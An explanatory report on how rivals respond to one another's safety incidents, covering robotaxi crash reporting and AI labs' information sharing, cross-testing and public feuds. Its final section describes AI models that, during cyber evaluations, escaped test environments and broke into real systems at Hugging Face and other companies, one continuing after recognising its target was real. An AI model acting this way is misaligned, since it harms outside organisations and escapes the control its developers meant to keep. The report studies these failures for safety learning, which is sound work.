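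Perhaps for that reason, Cruise's competitors said little against it in public. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members included Cruise and Waymo, joined other business groups in a letter asking the federal transport secretary for support. According to Marianas Variety's *US self-driving industry seeks federal support, cites China risk*, they argued that the technology could save thousands of lives a year and that China was investing heavily. The letter did not mention Cruise. Edwin Olson, the head of the smaller company May Mobility, said in Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023), "It's not about blame. It's about learning".

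Cruise published the Quinn Emanuel report with an edited version of an engineering firm's analysis attached, which made some learning possible. It had an incentive to publish, since the Justice Department later counted this in its favour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) used this material to draw safety engineering lessons that the original reports had left out. Other companies could check whether their cars would detect a person trapped underneath and remain still, but little is publicly known about whether they have checked.

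Waymo gained the most from Cruise's collapse and did not need to criticise Cruise to do so. Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* described the result as early as November 2023, and by mid-2026 Waymo had nearly 3,900 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Contagion seems to have been strong for a few months, while the competitive effect lasted.

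### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, required the report that Cruise falsified. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under some conditions, and the more common "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The duty begins when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts.

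NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The same deadline applies if a crash involving an automated driving system leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

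At the start of the second Trump administration, people in the industry speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Instead, the agency relaxed the order's requirements, starting in June 2025.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | First report within a day, another after ten days | One report within five days, updated if there is important news |
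| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report, however slight the damage | Monthly report if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the car was alone or struck something |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One report, unless another company has different information |
| Month without crashes | Report saying so | No report |

The order also stopped covering Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Most of the other changes removed duplication and paperwork. A longer deadline might even improve accuracy, although haste did not cause Cruise's false report, since its staff knew about the dragging before they filed it.

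Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A rival would need these items most, because without them it can learn that a car hit a fixed object at 17 miles an hour but not what the object was or why the car failed to stop. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that accounts of crashes on public roads should "rarely, if ever" be confidential.

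It also objected to the rule about notice. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio, involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators called. The data Ford collected from its cars was not in a form designed for reporting crashes. A company that collects less information therefore has fewer crashes to report, and may look safer than a competitor that monitors its cars closely.

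### Waymo and Tesla compare their records

Tesla began offering driverless taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Until spring 2026, it redacted the written account of every crash. In February 2026 it was the only company in the market that did so, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo left its accounts readable and published its own comparisons with human drivers. In 2025 it reported that its cars were five times safer than human drivers, and twelve times safer for pedestrians.

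In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, which companies were making roads safer. "I don't know who's on that list," she replied, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets." *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* reports that she would not say whether she meant Tesla. In her view, a company that was not open about its fleet had not done what was needed to "earn the right to make the road safer". She was disparaging competitors, though not by name, but her criticism was fair.

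Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the extra sensors made cars less safe because they could disagree with the cameras. He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November.

Outsiders used the federal data to make comparisons that the companies avoided. In early 2026 Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, estimated that Tesla's taxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Fortune (2026) repeated the estimate, which was based on only about 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles. One of these was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. Human drivers also leave many minor collisions unreported, so a company that reports nearly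 all of its own can look worse than it is.

In May 2026 Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims for all 17 crashes it had reported from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Electrek. The disclosed reports show that at least two of the crashes happened while an employee was steering the car remotely, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes. Public criticism may have influenced Tesla's decision. If so, rivalry over safety led to the release of information that NHTSA's rules had allowed Tesla to withhold.

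The raw totals can still mislead. EVWire counted 68 crash reports from Waymo for June 2026, against two each from Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. Waymo's fleet was far larger, and the federal reports omit the mileage needed for a fair comparison. Waymo publishes its mileage but chooses which human drivers to compare itself with. Safety experts told Axios in 2023 that earlier studies by Cruise and Waymo relied on limited or skewed data.

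### Recalls, repeated faults and evidence of learning

Disclosing a fault at one company does not always prevent similar crashes at another. In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars to correct software that had let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall notice was public, but that September a Tesla taxi in Austin pulled into a car park and hit a metal chain. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that NHTSA had investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software for the same tendency. Tesla may have tried to fix the problem and failed, since a thin chain is hard for cameras to detect.

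In most other cases from 2025 and 2026, regulators and companies dealt with one firm's fault at a time. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 because one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus. Austin's school district then documented about twenty similar violations, some after Waymo had changed its software, and Waymo issued a recall in December. Also in October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas over reports that their driver-assistance system ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash and published an estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at more than twice the speed.

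In none of these cases did a rival publicly say it had found and corrected the same fault in its own cars. Engineers at other companies may well have added school buses and chains to their simulations without announcing it. Recalls also record a company's own remedy, but seldom how a competitor with different software should fix the problem.

The federal data have produced comparisons and helped NHTSA investigate individual companies, but there is little evidence so far that rivals have learned much from them. The order was designed for finding defects. Unlike aviation's confidential reports, it does not cover near misses, and NHTSA does not employ analysts to warn other companies about problems found in one company's crash, as NASA does for airlines. Compulsory reporting was still worthwhile in the Cruise case, because the company had a legal duty to describe what happened after the first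 impact, which made it a crime to leave that out.

### The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium

Companies have also tried to learn from each other voluntarily. Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE International, which writes engineering standards, in April 2019, a year after the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving unit joined later. The consortium's first guidance, published that autumn, covered how to select, train and supervise safety drivers, the areas in which Uber had failed. Later documents covered other shared problems, such as which data a car should record so that investigators can reconstruct a crash.

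This is a limited form of pooling. Members agree on good practice and publish it, so companies outside the consortium can use it too, but they do not have to send each other reports of their own incidents. The consortium cannot inspect a member's cars or punish it for ignoring the guidance. It therefore resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care before outside certification more than it resembles INPO. Its effect on crashes is unknown. Cruise's parent company was a founder, but Cruise still misled regulators four years later.

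Other voluntary schemes have had mixed results. By late 2019 only 16 companies had sent NHTSA the safety self-assessments it requested, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB found that the assessments varied widely in detail and that NHTSA did not evaluate them. In Pennsylvania, every company applied for the voluntary permit, and state officials sent every application back for more information before approving it. The officials told the investigators that companies wanted the permit because it was the state's stamp of approval.

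## AI labs from 2023 to mid-2026: private exchange and public criticism

In July 2023 the leading AI labs formed an industry group, as reactor operators and chemical companies had done after disasters, though nothing comparable had yet happened in AI. The labs have used the group to warn one another in private. Over the same period, their researchers and chief executives became more willing to criticise each other in public.

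### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body for AI safety and security. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining, and its *Membership* page lists these six companies. Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models, have a documented record of safety work and intend to contribute. Elon Musk's lab xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not a member.

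The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). It publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and manages a fund for safety research. Its board has one employee from each member. The Forum partly fits the description of a neutral third party, because it sells no AI and has announced no power to punish anyone. But unlike the NASA staff who handle pilots' reports, its directors work for the competitors that would be reporting.

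In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards), tampering with training data |
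| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Who the attackers are, how they get in, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm to society on a large scale | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy |

Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members. The Forum described the scope as narrow, aimed at major risks to national security and public safety. Before the agreement, the Forum had tested briefings on Anthropic's jailbreak research and OpenAI's misuse reports, and had helped notify researchers at the other companies. The labs were publishing both the research and the reports anyway.

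In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It planned to test sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier labs.

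The update did not include the number of reports, name the members that had contributed or describe any fault that a warning had helped a lab fix. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the labs exchange something useful every week or a few files a year. NASA, by contrast, publishes monthly counts and de-identified reports. This would be harder for the Forum. Removing the name from a report keeps a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but with only six companies, the description of a fault may be enough to identify the lab. Publishing the details of a jailbreak could also help people use it.

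These are good reasons to keep the contents secret, but they do not explain why the Forum has published no totals. INPO also keeps its reports on nuclear plants secret, but its inspectors visit every member, so members can at least find out who is falling behind. The Forum has not described any inspections, or any penalty for a member that receives information without sharing its own.

### Does the agreement cover a lab's own accidents?

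The Forum's three categories are about models and the people who attack them, and none of the examples mentions a lab's own mistake. Suppose a model under test gets into a computer system its developer meant to keep it out of. The lab could report this as a capability of concern, since the Forum gives model autonomy as an example, or as a vulnerability, if a flaw in the model had compromised its safety. But if the cause was a badly configured test environment, the useful lesson would be about the lab's procedures, which the categories could cover only on a generous reading.

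Less dramatic failures fit the Forum's focus even less well. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The fault clearly affected the model's intended functionality, but it had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, the risks the Forum emphasises.

What a lab shares depends more on the consequences for the lab than on the agreement's wording. A lab that passes on a new jailbreak reveals that somebody found a clever way to attack its model, which happens to every lab, but reporting its own accident means admitting to poor work and creating a document that someone suing it might obtain. The agreement permits members to share accident reports but gives them no new reason to. The Forum took up incident reporting separately, in a May 2026 brief.

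### Sharing information about model copying

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns adversarial distillation, a threat from outside the group. This is when a developer collects large numbers of answers from a competitor's model, in breach of the competitor's terms of service, and trains its own model on them. The Forum's list of *Publications* includes a February 2026 brief on the subject. That April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors.

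Information about copied models is easy for labs to share. If a foreign developer copies one lab's model and sells it cheaply, the other labs may lose customers too. The copied lab is the victim and has nothing embarrassing to hide, and it can warn the others without revealing how it builds its models. The labs' willingness to share this information is therefore weak evidence that they would report their own mistakes.

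OpenAI and Anthropic also shared an interest in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the developer of such a model cannot withdraw access or update the safeguards after its release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Amodei's argument may be correct even though it also helps Anthropic's business. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

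### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were very good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on one test of whether a model would reveal a secret password. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

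Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In one test, an automated investigator examined each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* rated o3 as better behaved overall than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. The other three OpenAI models were much more willing to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorism. All the models from both companies sometimes encouraged a user's delusions, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often.

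Both labs worded their findings cautiously. OpenAI wrote that the Claude models "performed less well" on jailbreaks, and warned readers against sweeping conclusions because each lab knew its own models better. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, described GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as "somewhat more concerning" than its own models. It also disclosed that it relied heavily on Claude to score the results and that its test software may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Each lab knew the other was about to publish findings about it, so harsh language would have invited the same in return.

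It is less clear what the labs learned. OpenAI valued the unusual situations in Anthropic's tests but reported that the weaknesses they exposed largely matched its existing priorities. It repeatedly mentioned improvements in GPT-5, released earlier that month, which it credited to its own research. Anthropic's findings about flattery may have been the most useful part. OpenAI had recently withdrawn its flattering update, and Anthropic now publicly reported a related problem in one of its own models. This was close to a public self-check, though Anthropic did not present it as a response to OpenAI's failure.

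The labs were also in dispute that month. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. OpenAI said it had used its access for ordinary benchmarking and safety work. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told reporters that the cut-off was unrelated to the joint tests, according to TechBriefly. Even so, a lab that needs a rival's permission to test its model may lose that permission in a commercial dispute.

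### The Grok episode of July 2025

In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and published a stream of racist and antisemitic posts. xAI launched a new version, Grok 4, the next day. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Al-Sibai quotes Barak's post and one by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

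Their main complaint was that xAI had published no system card for Grok 4. Labs usually publish a system card (or model card) with a new model, describing how they tested it for dangerous capabilities and what they found. Barak called the omission "completely irresponsible" and said he could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. He also criticised Grok's companion mode for encouraging emotional dependence. Marks called the release "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Without a system card, however, nobody outside xAI could judge those tests.

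Both researchers worked for xAI's competitors, and their posts made those competitors look better, but they also gave credit to other rivals. Barak listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek among those that published such documents. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their safety testing too, but said they at least did some and wrote it up. The complaint was easy to verify, and xAI could answer it by publishing a document. xAI was not in the Forum, so its critics could not have raised the matter there.

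xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after releasing the model. The criticism may have hastened this, but so may new European rules on general-purpose AI, which began to apply that month. The document did not prevent further trouble. From late December 2025 Grok complied with requests to undress people in photographs. On 3 January xAI warned users that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that Grok made images only when users asked for them. He was blaming the users for something that a safeguard in the model could have refused.

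No competitor seems to have announced that it checked its own models after the antisemitic posts. Barak and Marks commented on how xAI had released its model but did not discuss whether their own labs' models could fail in the same way.

### Musk and Altman on deaths linked to their products

On 20 January 2026 Musk responded to a post linking ChatGPT to nine deaths, including a murder-suicide, by writing "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" (Newswav, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in a very fragile state. He said OpenAI had to protect them without making the product useless to everyone else, which he called "genuinely hard" in a passage quoted by Complex.

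Altman then criticized Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," he wrote, adding that he had felt unsafe the one time he rode in a car using it. NDTV also cites a 2024 report that linked the system to nearly 1,000 crashes and more than two dozen deaths. Altman also alluded to "some of the Grok decisions".

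Neither man's figures support a comparison. Like the crash totals for driverless taxis, they leave out how much people used each product, and a link between a product and a death does not show that the product caused it. Musk also had more than one reason to attack, since he owned a competing chatbot and was suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. MEXC reports that at least eight families or estates had brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. A jury had awarded $329 million in one case over Autopilot.

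Musk's warning could still have been sincere, even if he disliked OpenAI. But he identified no fault that OpenAI could fix, and Altman responded by attacking a different kind of product. Other labs could learn nothing from the exchange about protecting suicidal users. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to change ChatGPT than Musk's posts did.

### Altman on Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

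In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. It gave partners access so they could find and repair faults in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. The partners included Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, as well as Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI. Neowin reports that Sam Altman accused Anthropic on the Core Memory podcast of using fear to market Mythos (*Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*).

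Anthropic does not seem to have answered Altman directly. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, reports that in October Amodei defended the company's wider record by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions were costly, so they count against the idea that the warning was only a sales technique. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that the partners also received $100 million in usage credits. The credits could support either view, because they cost Anthropic money but also introduce large companies to a product they may later pay for.

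Some critics with no competing model to sell took a similar view. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic eventually added some safeguards and sold the model to anyone who would pay. He compared this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous. Amodei worked at OpenAI then, so both companies share this history, which makes people suspicious.

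In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the labs' sincerity, arguing that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote and that researchers without a stake in those companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. These points are persuasive about AI risk in general, but they do not settle whether Anthropic exaggerated what one model could do.

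Altman may have had motives besides rivalry. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that days earlier Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had asked the industry's leaders to moderate their language at a time when some of them faced personal attacks. Whatever the motive, the charge is awkward because a lab exposes itself to it by withholding a model and explaining the danger, and can avoid it by saying nothing.

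### Advertisements and other ordinary rivalry

Anthropic's warning about Mythos concerned a danger in its own product, so Altman was not reacting to a rival's accident. The best-known quarrel between the two companies did not follow an accident either. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran satirical advertisements with titles such as "Betrayal" and the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI was planning to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, denied that the campaign was about OpenAI, though few viewers probably believed this. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw a change of tone, since the two companies had mostly avoided naming each other before.

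The campaign was about trust and privacy rather than an incident, much like Virgin Atlantic's slogan about four engines. Anthropic had come closer to exploiting a rival's troubles in May 2025, when its billboards in San Francisco called the company "the one without all the drama". Many people took this as a reference to OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis, which was a management failure rather than a product failure.

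In late February 2026, Dario Amodei told his staff in a memo, which later leaked, that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, and the government had moved against Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, asks how much safety cooperation to expect from two companies whose leaders dislike each other so much.

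The labs continued to cooperate, at least where their interests coincided. Bloomberg's report on model copying appeared a month after the memo leaked. Cooperation may survive such feuds because different people handle it, much as safety staff at rival airlines tell each other about mistakes while their marketing departments compete. But chief executives decide how much their safety staff may share, and Anthropic had already shown that it could withdraw a rival's access to its models overnight.

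### Judging a rival's criticism

A critic's motives are hard to establish, and a criticism can be both sincere and self-serving. Critics are more likely to be sincere if they have criticised their own employer by the same standard, raised the matter before the incident, or offered the rival help in private. They are less likely to be sincere if they drop the subject once the rival has lost its customers. Outsiders can more easily check whether the criticism is accurate and whether the rival could act on it.

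| Criticism | Can outsiders check it? | What would answer it | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and Marks on Grok 4 | Yes, xAI had published no system card | Publishing one | Model card in August 2025 |
| Musk on ChatGPT | Partly, through the lawsuits | Unclear, as he named no fault | None known |
| Altman on Autopilot | Partly, but counts of deaths differ | Unclear, as he named no fault | None known |
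| Altman on Mythos | Hardly, since it concerns a motive | Evidence of the model's abilities | None known |

The Grok case is the only one of these in which the criticised firm did what its critics had asked, though other pressures may explain that. Similarly, Tesla released its crash accounts in 2026 after a Waymo executive had complained about companies that hid such information. In both cases the critics pointed to a missing disclosure, which takes a company much less work to supply than a safer product. Grok's later behaviour suggests that disclosure alone may change little.

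## The testing incidents of summer 2026: how each lab reacted

After an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own records for the fault OpenAI had disclosed. It announced the search in July 2026, apparently the first time a frontier lab had announced one of this kind. Within about a week, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that they had the same problem Anthropic had found. The incidents all happened during tests of how well models can break into computer systems. Labs run these tests before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the model can do.

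OpenAI's models got out of a test that OpenAI was running itself and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. In a separate failure, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' systems because of a fault in tests run with Irregular, a security contractor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity in their own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that the models were its own. The models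 had been looking for the answers to a very hard test they were taking.

OpenAI quickly disclosed its part in the attack, but Hugging Face was already reconstructing what had happened and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI (2026) titled its notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes a break-in sound like a joint project. OpenAI also used the notice to advertise its cyber models, inviting security teams to apply for access.

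The models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to that company. The release notes for a later version credit OpenAI's staff with reporting eight flaws, according to the blog of the software developer Willison (2026). Any customer could install the new version, so rival labs that used the software could benefit too.

Other AI executives wanted to know more. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for Anthropic and then for another rival, Thinking Machines Lab, called for details of what had happened. Fortune (2026) quoted a question about how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied on 24 July that it would publish a technical report "for everyone", but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline four days later.

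OpenAI's report appeared on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups. Rivals may have hastened its release, though OpenAI had promised further findings from the start. The report was unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs the company had missed. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. An engineer's warning about reactor valves had been lost within Babcock & Wilcox in a similar way.

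### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff saw signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which models had got into the real systems of three organisations.

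The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a lab that had read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have found nothing. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The company found it within two days of starting to look. The two victims it was able to contact had not noticed anything. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune she was surprised by how long the labs had taken to detect such behaviour.

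Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. It commended OpenAI for publishing its report and encouraged other labs to conduct similar reviews. It also named the contractor, Irregular, so its other customers knew where to look for similar incidents. Anthropic described its own incidents as "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's and gave four reasons.

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own records, before the victims noticed. It deserves credit for this, because it could probably have kept quiet. But OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and OpenAI's staff also detected their models' activity themselves, although only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

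OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used an open connection, as OpenAI's account confirms. This difference reflects better on Claude than on Anthropic, since a lab has less excuse for leaving a connection open than for missing an unknown flaw.

Anthropic also considered its case closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But one model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and this did not lead it to stop. Another, Mythos 5, considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. Anthropic reported both facts and conceded that Mythos 5's conduct fell short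 of what the company wanted.

The last difference was that Anthropic's most recent model had stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism", though it warned elsewhere in the post that three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that even this model had gone too far before stopping.

These differences are real, and some are useful to other labs. An engineer needs to know whether to look for an unknown flaw or an open connection, because they require different checks. But Anthropic listed only differences that favoured it. It could have added that its earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, while OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face after little more than a week.

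### How the warning reached the other labs

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into a real website. The site had the same name as an invented company in the exercise, as did one of the victims in Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 4 August as separate from the Hugging Face matter.

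Some later coverage traced the warning to the contractor, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four labs in late July. According to Anthropic, Irregular did not know about the open connection until Anthropic's review detected it. The dates fit Anthropic's account, and they suggest that OpenAI's disclosure ended up helping OpenAI. Eight days after publicly disclosing one failure in its tests, OpenAI learned of another.

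This is the best evidence so far that one AI lab's disclosure led others to find faults of their own. It also shows how an intermediary can help, because Irregular, which resembled a neutral third party, could see that several of its customers had the same problem. Babcock & Wilcox had been in a similar position with its valves but did not warn its customers.

Irregular, however, had a stake in how the incidents were described, because the labs paid it and the fault was at least partly its own. When Meta's case became public, Irregular told Reuters it was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed and not a "sophisticated cyber action", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). This was probably accurate, but it also made Irregular's mistake sound smaller. Labs that were not Irregular's customers could learn of the fault only if somebody published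 it.

The companies also described the cause differently. Anthropic cited a misunderstanding with its partner, OpenAI cited a misconfigured test environment, and Meta cited "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) shows how much attention the contractor then received. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter gave another explanation, saying that the tests had internet access for realism and that the two sides had never fully agreed on how to run them.

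The lesson for other labs depends on which version is right. Irregular could correct a wrong setting once for all its customers, but a misunderstanding about who checks the connection could recur with any contractor. OpenAI seems to have allowed for both possibilities. It planned to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests, and to contribute to a white paper Irregular was writing on how to run them safely.

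### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after the technology news site The Information had reported it. On the same day, Meta launched a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) and a CNN report quoted by Willison both date the confirmation to 5 August, but *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates it to Thursday, which was 6 August.

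Meta's spokesperson said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", whereas Anthropic had stressed how its case differed from a rival's. The spokesperson added that Meta was investigating and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts.

Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that her team had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Irregular had told Google about the intrusions in late July.

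| Lab | When it learned | When the public learned | Delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 6 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days | OpenAI |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | About a week | The Information, then Meta |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About seven weeks | Wall Street Journal, then Google |

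Google felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google's reasons, according to The Wall Street Journal as quoted by Willison, were that the model had caused the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real.

A lab could reasonably want a threshold for disclosure, since announcing every trivial error would bury the important ones. But Gemini had entered protected systems at three real companies, which is hard to call trivial. Anthropic had published a case in which its model stopped on its own, and aviation's reporting systems exist largely to collect events that did no harm.

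Google's silence probably deprived its rivals of little technical knowledge, because Anthropic had already described the fault and Irregular had corrected it. But it distorted the comparison between labs. When Willison joked on 6 August that Gemini needed "to catch up" with the other companies' models, Google already knew that it had the same problem, and for six more weeks it looked safer than competitors that had been more open. Airbus also gained from a rival's troubles without saying anything, but it had no undisclosed crash of its own.

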